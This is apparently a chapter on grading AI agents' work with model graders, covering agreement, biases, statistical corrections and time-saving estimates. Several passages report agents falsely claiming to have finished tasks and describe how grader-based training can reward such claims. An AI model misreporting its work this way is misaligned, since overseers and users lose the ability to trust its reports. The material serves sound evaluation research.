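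The most accurate combination used Gemini 3 Flash and a simple method that showed the model the task, the agent's actions and 48 screenshots spread evenly over the run. None of the more elaborate methods was significantly better than the simple method with any of the five models. WebJudge scored 3.1 percentage points lower than the simple method and used about 20 times as much text and image data. Its selection of screenshots may matter less with models that can read long inputs.

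Any two students agreed on 88.4% of runs before discussion, so a grader that is right about 91% of the time is roughly as consistent with the final labels as the students were with one another. That is good enough to rank most agents. The success rates from the best grader put the 24 combinations of agent and benchmark in nearly the same order as the human labels did, but poorer graders moved some combinations by up to 13 places.

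The kind of mistake depended on which model did the grading. Wang and colleagues examined the runs that at least four of the five more elaborate methods misjudged. With GPT-5-mini, 30 of the 48 misjudged runs were successes marked as failures. The grader often relied too heavily on the last screenshot and overlooked that the agent had finished the task earlier, or it missed a change that the screen didn't show. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 71 of 78 were failures marked as successes. Often the agent had done only part of the task or had ignored a condition, such as finding the *nearest* car park.

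Studies of other long tasks report similar levels of agreement. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) tests agents on extended data analysis. People regraded 450 items without seeing the model grader's verdicts, and agreed with 93.1% of them. They disagreed with 22 of the model's 225 passes (about 10%) and 9 of its 225 fails (4%), so a pass was more than twice as likely to be wrong as a fail.

A newer model is not always a better grader. *ProMemAgent* (2026) covers assistants that have to remember to offer help at the right moment. GPT-5-mini agreed with two human annotators 95.3% of the time on average, slightly more than the annotators agreed with each other. The newer GPT-5.6 Luna agreed with them only about 90% of the time. But in *PAUSE* (2026), a test of personal assistants, GPT-5-mini agreed with people less than GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did, especially on hard tasks. Evaluators have to test a grader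 on the kind of work it will grade, rather than choose it by its release date or its rank on general benchmarks.

These figures also depend on what the people saw. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) gave three annotators the same material as its model graders, including the grading instructions, the criteria for success and a list of changes to the database. This makes the comparison of judgement fair, but if the material doesn't show a fault, the people and the models will both miss it, and agreement will look high.

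### Biases and how to measure them

A model grader's random mistakes make its scores less precise, but a bias can consistently favour one agent over another. Since 2023, research on chatbots has found several biases in model graders, including a preference for work shown in a certain position, for longer work and for the grader's own work. The size of each bias depends on the model and the prompt, so figures for GPT-4 are a poor guide to a grader chosen today.

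**Position.** A grader that compares two letters may favour the one it reads first. To measure this, the evaluator submits each pair in both orders. If the letter read first wins 60% of the comparisons, the grader favours the first position, because each letter came first equally often. The evaluator can then count a win only when the same letter wins in both orders, and count the other pairs as ties. Randomising the order, as with human graders, takes only one comparison per pair but leaves each verdict less reliable. Most of the recent studies of agents' work had graders judge one run at a time, which avoids this bias, so they give no estimate of its size in newer models.

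A grader's preference for longer work doesn't prove bias, because longer work is often better. To test for bias, the evaluator can add a few repetitive sentences to a letter and see whether its score rises, or check whether the grader picks the longer of two letters more often than experts do. Precise criteria help because padding a letter doesn't correct a wrong amount in it. Artificial Analysis adjusts scores for length on HealthBench, a test of replies to health questions. Such an adjustment can go too far and penalise an answer that needs to be long, so the evaluator should also compare the adjusted scores with experts' verdicts.

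Wang and colleagues tested whether graders were more likely to pass failed runs when the agent used a model from the grader's own family, after adjusting for each grader's general leniency. GPT-5-mini's false-pass rate was 2.1 percentage points higher for its own family, which is within the margin of error. Qwen was harsher on its own family, with a false-pass rate 8.8 points lower.

GDPval gives more cause for concern. Its grader, based on GPT-5, came closest to the experts' level of agreement when it judged work by other developers' models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to earlier evidence that models favour their own answers, although lower agreement doesn't prove that the grader was too generous. The two studies may differ because their graders look at different types of evidence. Xue and colleagues argue that a grader that looks mainly at screenshots of websites sees little text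 written by a model. GDPval's grader, by contrast, reads whole reports.

The usual remedy is a panel of models from different developers. Artificial Analysis uses Claude, GPT and Gemini models to grade AA-Briefcase, but only one of the three judges each comparison. If each model favoured its own family, the panel would reduce the bias, but an agent built on Claude would still benefit in about a third of its comparisons and an agent built on Kimi in none.

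**Confident claims of success.** Agents sometimes say they have done something they haven't, and graders may accept the claim. In one of Lù and colleagues' examples, an agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and then wrote that it had succeeded. The grader repeated the claim and passed the run. In another, a user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put Cocoa Puffs in the basket and stopped, but the grader wrote that the agent had bought them.

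An evaluator can measure this bias by grading the same runs with and without the agent's account of what it did. When Wang and colleagues added the agent's reasoning to three screenshots, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 87.3% to 88.9% and Qwen's stayed at 84.0%. Neither model became less accurate overall, but either could still have wrongly passed more failed runs. WebJudge avoids the problem by ignoring the agent's final answer, because Xue and colleagues found that false claims in final answers often misled another grader. This doesn't work when the answer is the work being graded. For example, a grader has to read a refund letter and check it against the refund record.

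### Rewarding an agent for the grader's approval

Developers also use model graders to train agents. The agent attempts a task many times, the grader scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. If the grader scores false claims of success as real successes, training rewards the agent for making them. Scores can then keep rising while the work gets worse. Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton that showed how training against an imperfect reward model predictably degrades performance.

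Wang and colleagues also trained four copies of a small phone agent that differed only in what graded their attempts. A rule-based check graded one copy, and a different model graded each of the other three. Accuracy here is how often each grader agreed with people, and success is the agent's best result on the easier tasks after training.

| Grader used in training | Grader's accuracy | Precision | Agent's success rate |
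|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based check | 94.6% | 98.6% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 86.9% | 45.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 93.7% | 42.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.8% | 80.2% | 39.9% |

More accurate graders produced better agents. GPT-5.2 and Qwen were equally accurate as graders, but GPT-5.2 had higher precision and produced a slightly better agent. That would fit with rewarding failed attempts doing more damage than missing successful ones, but the evidence is weak because the two agents tied on the full set of tasks at the end of training. The rule-based check may also have had an advantage, since a similar check measured the final results.

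The experiment shows that a grader's errors can make an agent worse, but not that any of the agents learned to exploit those errors. To find out, an evaluator would have to track the grader's scores and people's verdicts throughout training and see whether they diverge.

Even without training, an agent can exploit a grader's mistakes if it is allowed to keep trying. Suppose a refund agent rewrites each letter until the grader accepts it, and the grader accepts 95% of good letters and 20% of bad ones. On ordinary requests, where three drafts in four are good, about 93% of the accepted letters are good. On difficult requests, where only one draft in ten is good, about 65% of the accepted letters are bad. Every request ends with an accepted letter, so the pass rate is 100% for both kinds of request.

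Having a model choose among drafts can still be worthwhile. OpenAI had GPT-5 produce four versions of its GDPval work and used another copy of GPT-5 to pick the best, as one of several changes meant to improve the results. The safeguard is to have the final work evaluated by a grader that played no part in producing it. OpenAI used human experts for this. A different model is cheaper, but it may miss some of the same errors as the first grader.

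### Can a model grade work it couldn't do?

Model graders will be least useful on the hardest tasks if they can only grade tasks they can do themselves. Their defenders reply that checking work is often easier than doing it. Finding a hotel that meets five conditions can take an hour, while confirming that it meets them takes a minute. The grader also sees how the run ended, which the agent didn't know when it chose each step.

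The phone tasks offer some support for this view. The four agents, one of which used GPT-5-mini, failed 47% of their runs, yet GPT-5-mini graded about 91% of the runs correctly. The figures aren't directly comparable, because a grader that guesses will be right about half the time, while an agent that taps at random will almost never finish a task.

*Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) finds that on tasks with known answers, rankings based on pairwise comparisons strongly agree with rankings based on accuracy. This supports using pairwise comparisons for leaderboards. But mistakes in individual comparisons can cancel out over thousands of them, so a reliable ranking doesn't mean that any single verdict is right.

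Sceptics point to mistakes that a grader misses because it would make them itself. In Surge AI's tax test, GPT-6 Astra never mentioned the deadline that could cost Anna her tax break. It would probably miss the same omission in another agent's advice if it graded without a rubric. GPT-5-mini's weaker grading of hard tasks in *PAUSE* fits this concern, as does METR's finding that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Some work also can't be checked quickly. For example, judging whether an experiment is worth running requires much of the same knowledge as designing it.

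Differences in who supplies the missing knowledge explain much of the disagreement. If a tax expert adds the criterion "mentions the August 2027 deadline", GPT-6 Astra only has to look for a date, which it can do reliably even though it didn't identify the deadline itself. A reference answer or a database the grader can query helps in the same way. So a model can grade work beyond its own ability if someone else has already done the difficult part of the checking. Without that help, its approval of expert work is weak evidence that the work is good, particularly when the most likely fault is an omission.

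### A model reads the refund letters

The refund letters suit a model grader because the shop has already written the criteria and the records contain the facts. The evaluator uses the prompt above and lets the grader look up names and addresses in the shop's database. The grader comes from a different developer than the model behind the refund agent, and the evaluator leaves out the agent's summary of each run.

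The grader finishes the 160 letters in 15 minutes and accepts 130 of them, ten more than people did. That would put the agent's success rate at 65% of the 200 runs, compared with 60% when people did the grading. The grader may have passed ten bad letters and made no other mistakes, or it may have passed 25 bad letters and rejected 15 good ones.

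## Checking a grader and correcting its score

To find out which letters the model grader got wrong, the evaluator has to compare its verdicts with people's, run by run.

Suppose the shop changes the agent's instructions and runs the new version on 200 requests. The grader passes 120 of the runs, or 60%, with any run that fails the database comparison counted as a fail. People who graded the old version also passed 60% of its runs, so the shop might conclude that nothing has changed. The evaluator then picks 60 of the 200 runs at random, and staff grade them without seeing the grader's verdicts.

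| | People: good | People: bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: pass | 27 | 9 | 36 |
| Grader: fail | 3 | 21 | 24 |
| Total | 30 | 30 | 60 |

### Sensitivity, specificity and kappa

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of good runs that the grader passes, here 27/30 = 0.90. Specificity is the share of bad runs that the grader fails, here 21/30 = 0.70. So this grader wrongly fails 10% of good runs and wrongly passes 30% of bad runs.

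Raw agreement is the share of all runs on which the grader and the people give the same verdict, (27 + 21)/60 = 0.80. It can be high for a useless grader. If an agent succeeds in 95% of its runs, a grader that passes everything agrees with people 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

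The grader passes 60% of the 60 runs and people pass 50%. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would pass 0.60 × 0.50 = 30% of the runs and both would fail 0.40 × 0.50 = 20%, so chance agreement is 0.50. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.60. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0, which the grader that passes everything gets, means no more agreement than chance would produce.

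An overall kappa can hide large differences between criteria. In *TimeSage-EV* (2026), a test of agents that analyse data over time, people checked a model grader's verdicts on 300 outputs. Kappa was 0.88 for whether the answer covered the key points and 0.92 for whether its claims were faithful to the evidence, but only 0.67 for quality. The shop should calculate agreement separately for the explanation of the refund and the tone of the letter.

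Measuring how closely people agree with one another also helps show how much a model grader could improve. For *PAST-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of personal agents, two people independently scored 48 samples without seeing the model grader's scores. Their scores were within 0.25 of each other on 97.9% of the samples, while the model's score was that close to their average on only 68.8%. The second figure alone would not have shown that the model had considerable room to improve.

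A grader with a high kappa can still have an inaccurate pass rate. If the shop's grader had a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.90, kappa would still be 0.60, but the grader would pass about 40% of the runs instead of 60%. Arawjo (2026) simulated studies in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* in which a biased model grader scored two equally good systems. In one case with a kappa of 0.81, a standard statistical test found a difference about 37% of the time instead of the intended 5%. For scores on a rating scale, false findings were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, probably because a grader with a consistent bias and little random error makes the false difference look more certain.

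### Correcting the pass rate

Sensitivity and specificity make it possible to estimate the agent's true success rate from the grader's pass rate. Let θ be the true rate, *p* the pass rate, *Se* the sensitivity and *Sp* the specificity. The grader passes a share *Se* of the good runs and 1 − *Sp* of the bad ones, so

*p* = θ·*Se* + (1 − θ)(1 − *Sp*).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (*p* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1).

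For the refund agent, the corrected score is (0.60 + 0.70 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.30/0.60 = 0.50. As a check, if 100 of the 200 runs are good, the grader should pass 90 of them and 30 of the 100 bad ones, for a total of 120, or 0.60 of the runs.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model graders, and its main example happens to have the same error rates as the shop's grader. A grader with these error rates overstates success rates below 75% and understates those above. If the agent's true success rate rose from 50% to 90%, the pass rate would rise only from 60% to 84%.

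The corrected rate is much less certain than the formula suggests. Lee and colleagues derive its variance from three sources of chance error: the pass rate, the specificity and the sensitivity. Leaving out their small-sample adjustments, the 95% margin is

1.96 × √[ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)²·*Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*m*₀ + θ²·*Se*(1 − *Se*)/*m*₁ ] / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1).

Here *n* is the number of runs that only the model graded, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of bad and good runs that people graded. The grader passed 84 of the other 140 runs, again 60%. With *n* = 140 and *m*₀ = *m*₁ = 30, the margin is 0.21, or about 21 percentage points either way.

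The 60 human grades alone give a better estimate than the same grades combined with 140 model verdicts and a correction. People judged half of the runs good, with a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.50 × 0.50/60) = 0.13.

One reason is that the formula divides by *Se* + *Sp* − 1, which is 0.60 here. As the true success rate goes from 0% to 100%, this grader's pass rate goes only from 30% to 90%. The correction stretches those 60 points back to 100, which also makes every chance error two-thirds larger. If a grader passes 60% of good runs and 60% of bad ones, the denominator is zero and no correction is possible. The other reason is that the formula uses the human grades only to measure the grader's mistakes, and not as direct evidence that 30 of 60 randomly chosen runs were good.

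Correcting a model grader's score can give a better estimate than the same number of human grades alone if the grader is accurate enough. When its sensitivity and specificity are equal and half the runs are good, both must exceed about 0.85, even with unlimited model verdicts. Lee and colleagues tested seven model graders on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two chatbots' replies, and none was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

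### Prediction-powered inference

Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference in 2023. It combines a small set of human grades with a larger set of grades from a model that may be biased. The evaluator starts with the model's pass rate on the runs that people didn't grade, then subtracts the amount by which the model's pass rate exceeded the human pass rate on the runs that people did grade. For the refund agent, the model passed 60% of the 140 runs that people didn't grade. On the 60 runs they did grade, the model passed 60% and people passed 50%, so the estimate is 60% minus 10 points, which is again 50%.

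The variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a margin of ±0.14, slightly wider than the margin for the human grades alone. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that the plain method can do worse than human grades alone when the model's verdicts vary a lot but correlate too weakly with people's verdicts.

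*PPI++* (2023) repairs this by letting the evaluator decide how much weight to give the model. For a success rate, the tuned estimate is

people's pass rate + λ × (model's pass rate on ungraded runs − model's pass rate on graded runs).

A weight λ of 0 ignores the grader, and a weight of 1 gives the plain method. The best weight here is about 0.44. The grader passed 60% of both the graded and the ungraded runs, so the estimate stays at 50%, but its margin shrinks to ±11 points. If the grader had passed 70% of the ungraded runs, that would have suggested that the 60 graded runs were worse than usual by chance, and the estimate would have risen by 4.4 points to 54.4%.

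| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Model's 60% with the correction formula | 50% | ±21 points |
| Plain prediction-powered inference | 50% | ±14 points |
| 60 human grades alone | 50% | ±13 points |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 50% | ±11 points |

The best of these estimates puts the new version's success rate between 39% and 61%. The old version's 60% is just inside that range, so the shop has reason to suspect that the new instructions made the agent worse but can't be sure.

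Chen and colleagues found the same order when they tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes. They compared Claude Opus 4 with three other models, used people's votes on 10% of the comparisons (roughly 40 to 50 votes for each pair), and had GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 judge the rest. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with tuning, 35 to 44 with the plain method and 76 to 96 with the correction formula. Without any correction, the intervals for some pairs never contained the true rate in 1,000 random splits of the data. But 40 to 50 human votes alone would give an interval about 25 points wide, so adding these weak graders' judgments didn't narrow the interval, even with tuning.

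Newer methods try to make better use of a mediocre grader. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) uses about 55,000 human comparisons of chatbots, on which GPT-5.2 agreed with people 68% of the time. It trains a second program to predict where GPT-5.2 will agree with people and uses GPT-5.2's verdicts only there. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) adapts prediction-powered inference to graders that give a few fixed answers or whose scores don't increase linearly with people's. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) models the grader's error rates directly but limits how high they can be.

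*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if the grader is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the number of human grades needed by more than half. The savings are therefore smallest for the newest models, for which nobody has a better grader.

### How many runs people should grade

Arawjo recommends at least 30 human grades for each agent and gives no statistics below 15. Whether the model's verdicts then add much depends on ρ², the squared correlation between them and people's. If people grade *n* of *N* runs, tuned prediction-powered inference is about as precise as

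*n* / (1 − ρ²(1 − *n*/*N*))

human grades alone. The shop's grader has a ρ² of 0.375, so its 60 human grades are worth about 81. At four minutes a run, the 21 extra grades save one member of staff less than an hour and a half. Arawjo suggests aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and not bothering with the model below 0.2.

Having the model grade more runs reduces the number of human grades needed, but by less and less. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) shows that this number can never fall below 1 − ρ² of what people would need without the model. For a margin of ±5 points around a 50% success rate, people would need to grade about 384 runs without the model. With the shop's grader, they would need to grade 259 if the model graded 2,000 runs, and still 240 if it graded a million. A better grader would reduce the human grading far more than extra runs would.

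These totals can hide a shortage of one kind of run. The specificity of 0.70 rests on 30 bad runs and has a margin of error of 0.16. If the agent succeeded 95% of the time, 60 random runs would include about three bad ones, too few to say much about specificity. A random sample would contain even fewer examples of a rare fault. Four of the old version's 200 letters passed the database comparison but revealed another customer's details, so a random sample of 60 would contain about one such letter. Planted examples can supply the missing cases. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) add in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that evaluators looking for rare incidents should mainly try to avoid missing any, because people can easily check the few cases the grader reports.

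### Choosing the sample

The sample must be random because the correction assumes that the grader is as accurate on the other runs as on the sampled ones. If staff choose which runs to grade, they may start with short letters or easy requests, on which the grader makes fewer mistakes. The evaluator would then underestimate the grader's errors on the rest, and grading more easy letters wouldn't fix this.

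A random sample can give some runs a higher chance of selection than others, as long as every run's chance is known and above zero. For example, the evaluator could have people grade all 80 runs that the model failed and a random quarter of the 120 it passed, then count each of the 30 graded passes four times. Kim recommends grading more of the work on which the model predicts people's verdicts poorly. This moderately reduces the number of human grades needed, by up to about 13% when the model is very good on one kind of work and nearly useless on another, and by barely 2% when the difference is smaller.

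The evaluator must also keep these runs from anyone improving the grader. If a developer reads the nine false passes and rewrites the prompt until the grader catches them, the grader will look more accurate on those 60 runs than it is on new ones. Arawjo treats even informal adjustments like this as cheating and advises using a separate set of runs to improve the prompt.

Stopping early can mislead too. If the shop recalculates the margin after each graded run and stops as soon as the result looks decisive, it has many chances to be fooled by a lucky streak. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, simulated 200 evaluations of up to 3,000 runs each and recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after every run. The interval contained the true rate at every check in only 53.5% of the evaluations. A type of interval designed for repeated checking did so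 in 99.5%, but was wider. It is simpler to fix the number of human grades in advance.

### Comparing agents

The correction formula seems to let you measure a grader's error rates once and apply them to every agent, which is its main advantage over prediction-powered inference. Lee and colleagues show that it remains accurate even if the share of good runs is higher or lower than among the runs people graded. The shop could then correct next week's score without new human grades.

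This correction works only if the grader's mistakes depend only on whether the work is good. Suppose another version of the refund agent also succeeds half the time but writes longer letters, and the grader passes 75% of its good runs instead of 90%. The pass rate is 0.50 × 0.75 + 0.50 × 0.30 = 52.5%. With the old error rates, the corrected figure is (0.525 + 0.70 − 1)/0.60 = 37.5%, which is 12.5 points below the true success rate. The shop would therefore reject a version that is just as good.

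In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found a real case in which correcting the grader's scores made a comparison between two models less accurate. The models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered biology questions whose correct answers were known, and Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. The grader, Mistral Large, was much better at judging Qwen's answers than Gemma's, on which it was little better than chance. Its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Tuned prediction-powered inference, using separate human grades for each model, put Gemma ahead by 14.9 points, about three times its true lead. No method fully made up for the grader's poor accuracy on Gemma's answers.

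These were exam questions, and agents' runs differ in more ways than exam answers do. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of web agents' runs in AgentRewardBench, in which three model graders passed 84% to 88% of the successful runs in the shortest third but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. Long runs probably involve harder tasks, so length itself may not be the cause. Whatever the cause, an agent that takes longer routes to success would score lower than an equally successful agent that takes shorter ones. In a partly simulated test with four agents, applying the same correction to every agent gave errors of up to 24.5 points and never produced the right ranking in 250 attempts. When people graded a random sample of each agent's runs, the average error for every agent stayed below 0.3 points.

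Evaluators could first check whether the grader's error rates are similar for the models and share them only if they are. But Fiedler points out that this check requires human grades for each model, which reduces the amount of human grading saved. The check can also miss a difference that matters. On mathematics questions, the two models were practically tied and the grader's error rates were not clearly different, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind. When two agents are close, the evaluator should have people grade both agents' work.

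### When to repeat the check

People need to grade new runs when the agent changes, because the new version may make mistakes that the grader handles differently. They also need to do this when the requests change, such as when the shop starts selling furniture and customers begin to report damage to one part of an order. If only the grader changes, the shop can use the new grader on the 60 runs that people have already graded and recalculate its error rates, provided that nobody used those runs to improve the new grader. If the rubric changes, people may have to regrade the runs, since they judged them by different criteria.

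If fully checking every weekly version costs too much, the shop could have the model grade every version and ask staff to grade 60 runs only before releasing one. The weekly pass rates would then serve as a rough warning. Anyone who publishes a score should include the grader's exact model and prompt, its sensitivity and specificity, the number of human grades, how the evaluator chose the runs for people to grade, and the corrected rate.

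### When the people are wrong too

All of these methods treat people's verdicts as correct, but people disagree. The shop's two graders did, and METR's maintainers rejected some changes that their own projects had already merged.

Correction can only bring a model's score into line with people's grades, including their mistakes. Suppose 80% of an agent's runs are good and the model grades every run correctly, but people misjudge 10% of the good runs and 10% of the bad ones. People will then accept 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 74% of the runs. Measured against their verdicts, the perfect grader appears to have a sensitivity of 0.97 and a specificity of 0.69, and the formula changes its accurate 80% to 74%. Prediction-powered inference would do the same.

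For factual criteria, the remedy is a better reference. Besides looking up the order when two people disagree, the evaluator can recheck runs on which both people disagree with the model. But rechecking only those runs would favour the model, because mistakes it shares with the people would remain. The evaluator should therefore also recheck a random sample of the runs on which the model and both people agreed.

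More checking won't settle whether a letter is warm enough, so the evaluator can score what share of suitable readers would accept the letter instead of whether it is good. If three of five graders would send a letter, its reference value is 0.6, and a model grader does well if it predicts that share. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) takes a related approach. One of its measures is how much the spread of the grader's ratings differs from the spread of people's ratings.

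To avoid human grading, some evaluators infer each grader's error rates from how often several models agree. Ameur and colleagues show that three graders are enough in principle, if their mistakes are independent once the features of the run are taken into account. But graders often make the same mistakes, especially when they are built on the same model, and evaluators can't tell how often this happens from the verdicts alone. In simulations, the method's average error rose from 0.9 to 3.4 points as the graders' mistakes became more alike, while the error of a method that had people grade a random 10% of runs stayed within one point. Ameur and colleagues recommend using the human grades for the main estimate and the panel of models to test how sensitive that estimate is to different assumptions.

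## Measuring usefulness after delivery

The usefulness of an agent's work depends on what happens after delivery, such as whether staff send a letter the agent drafted and whether the customer has to write again. Outcome measures record these events, whereas graders judge the work before anyone has used it.

Outcomes lie at different distances from the agent's work. The table lists the usual measures from nearest to farthest.

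| Measure | For the refund agent | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Staff send the agent's letter | Faults the reviewer overlooked |
| Edited | How much staff change before sending | Whether the changes mattered |
| Reverted | The shop later corrects the refund or the letter | Faults nobody noticed or bothered to fix |
| Time saved | Staff minutes per request, including checks and repairs | Whether the letters got better or worse |
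| Final output | Refund cases closed without further contact | Customers who gave up instead of writing again |
| Income | The shop's profit | Other causes of the change, and costs that fall on other people |

The shop can see within minutes whether an employee sends a letter, and the employee's decision depends mostly on the letter. Profit matters more to the owner, but it takes months to change and also depends on prices, suppliers and the season.

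Acceptance is weaker evidence of quality after a quick review than after a careful one. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers software projects at 224 organisations that develop AI. By June 2026, reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines on code changes made with AI as they had on code changes in early 2024, and 46% as many on changes made without AI. They may have been reviewing less carefully, or they may have found less to correct.

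Edits are just as hard to interpret without a stated reason, because their size doesn't show how serious the fault was. Correcting a wrong refund amount may take two keystrokes, while an employee who dislikes the agent's greeting may rewrite a whole paragraph that was fine. A revert shows that someone found a serious fault, but the absence of one doesn't show that the work was sound. People often patch faulty work instead of undoing it, and some actions, such as sending a letter, can't be undone.

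### When the refund agent saves time

Suppose an employee needs 12 minutes to write a reply and 4 minutes to review one from the agent. If the reply isn't usable, the employee discards it and writes a new one. Let *H* be the writing time, *R* the review time and *w* the share of replies that are usable. The expected time per request is

*T* = *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*.

The best estimate of the agent's success rate is 50%, which gives 4 + 0.5 × 12 = 10 minutes, a saving of 2 minutes. Using the state check's pass rate of 80% instead gives 4 + 0.2 × 12 = 6.4 minutes, a saving of 5.6 minutes. A manager who relied on the state check would expect almost three times the real saving.

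The agent saves time only if *T* is less than *H*, which simplifies to *w* > *R*/*H*, so it breaks even when it gets 4/12, or one third, of its replies right. This rate rises if replies take longer to check. If reviewing one took 9 minutes, the agent would have to get 75% right to break even. The estimate of 50% has a margin of 11 points either way, which puts the expected time between 8.7 and 11.3 minutes, and the agent appears to save time anywhere in that range.

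This calculation assumes that the reviewer catches every bad reply. When the shop planted ten faulty letters among the old version's replies, each of its two graders missed two. Let *m* be the share of bad replies the reviewer misses and *L* the time the shop later spends on each one, answering the customer's complaint and correcting the mistake. Then

*T* = *R* + (1 − *w*)[(1 − *m*)*H* + *mL*].

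If *m* is 20% and *L* is 30 minutes, the expected time is 4 + 0.5 × (0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 30) = 11.8 minutes, and the saving almost disappears. The break-even rate rises from 33% to 49%, which is well inside the margin of error around 50%, so the shop can no longer tell whether the agent saves time.

Employees also make mistakes in their own letters. If 3% of those letters lead to the same 30 minutes of extra work, a reply written without the agent takes an average of 12.9 minutes. The agent's figure also rises, to about 12.2 minutes, because employees still write many of the replies. If employees could repair a bad draft in 5 minutes instead of starting again, the 11.8 minutes would fall to 9. Making drafts easier to fix could help this shop as much as increasing the share that are correct.

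### GDPval's estimates of time and cost

Patwardhan and colleagues made the same kind of calculation for the professional tasks in GDPval. A professional took 404 minutes on average to do a task, and an expert took 109 minutes to review a model's version for the first time. The researchers also counted the model's running time, and they treated its win rate against the professional as the share of its work that was usable. The table gives the speed of each approach relative to a professional working alone.

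| Model | Win rate | Model alone, no review | Try once, then do it yourself | Keep trying until it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

GPT-5 finished its version in about four and a half minutes, 90 times as fast as the professional. Including the time for an expert to review the results and redo the 61% of tasks where GPT-5's version lost, the process was only 12% faster than having the professional do the work alone. Using GPT-4o made the professional slower, because its win rate was below the break-even rate of about 27% (109/404). GPT-5 was 474 times cheaper than a professional before review and redone work were included, and 1.18 times cheaper afterward.

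The last column assumes that the expert asks for a new version after every failure. If each attempt succeeds with probability *w*, the expected time is the running and review time for one attempt divided by *w*. For GPT-5 that is about 113.5/0.39 = 291 minutes. For the refund agent, ignoring missed errors, it would be 4/0.5 = 8 minutes. But a failed task is probably harder than average. An agent that misunderstands a refund to a gift card will often misunderstand it again, and each further attempt requires another review.

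These are projections from averages, and nobody in the study worked this way. They are pessimistic in one respect, because they count every loss as work to redo from scratch. In about 71% of ratings of GPT-5's losing deliverables, other experts judged the work usable or even better than the professional's. Patwardhan and colleagues add that reviewers would get faster with practice. But the figures leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, and the experts could compare the model's work with a finished professional version, which an ordinary user wouldn't have.

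The models are also old. GPT-5.2 Pro later reached 74%, counting ties. With that figure, and ignoring the model's running time, the formula gives 109 + 0.26 × 404 = 214 minutes, or 1.9 times the speed of a professional alone.

### METR's trials with developers

The most direct way to measure time saved is to have people do similar work with and without AI, choosing at random who uses it or when. Early trials of this kind tested autocomplete, which suggests code as a programmer types. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three company trials covering 4,867 developers. Developers with access to autocomplete completed 26% more tasks, but the standard error was 10.3 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 46%.

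METR's 2025 trial randomised tasks instead of people. Experienced open-source developers listed work they meant to do on their own projects, and METR assigned each task to be done with or without AI. With the tools available between February and June 2025, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers believed that AI had made them faster (Bowley, 2026, *METR’s developer productivity research*), so a survey alone would have shown a time saving instead of a slowdown.

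The slowdown result is now out of date because the tools have changed greatly. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced the returning developers' time by 18%, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new developers, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's time.

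METR doesn't trust these estimates, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people more selective.

Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the rest. The average saving is 20%. If the developer keeps two of the four out of the trial because doing them by hand would be miserable, the trial covers eight tasks and finds a saving of 12.5%. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis of the actual data by the blogger TFD (2026), estimated a 12% speedup on tasks that developers had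 expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall. Leaving out tasks of that kind would lower the average.

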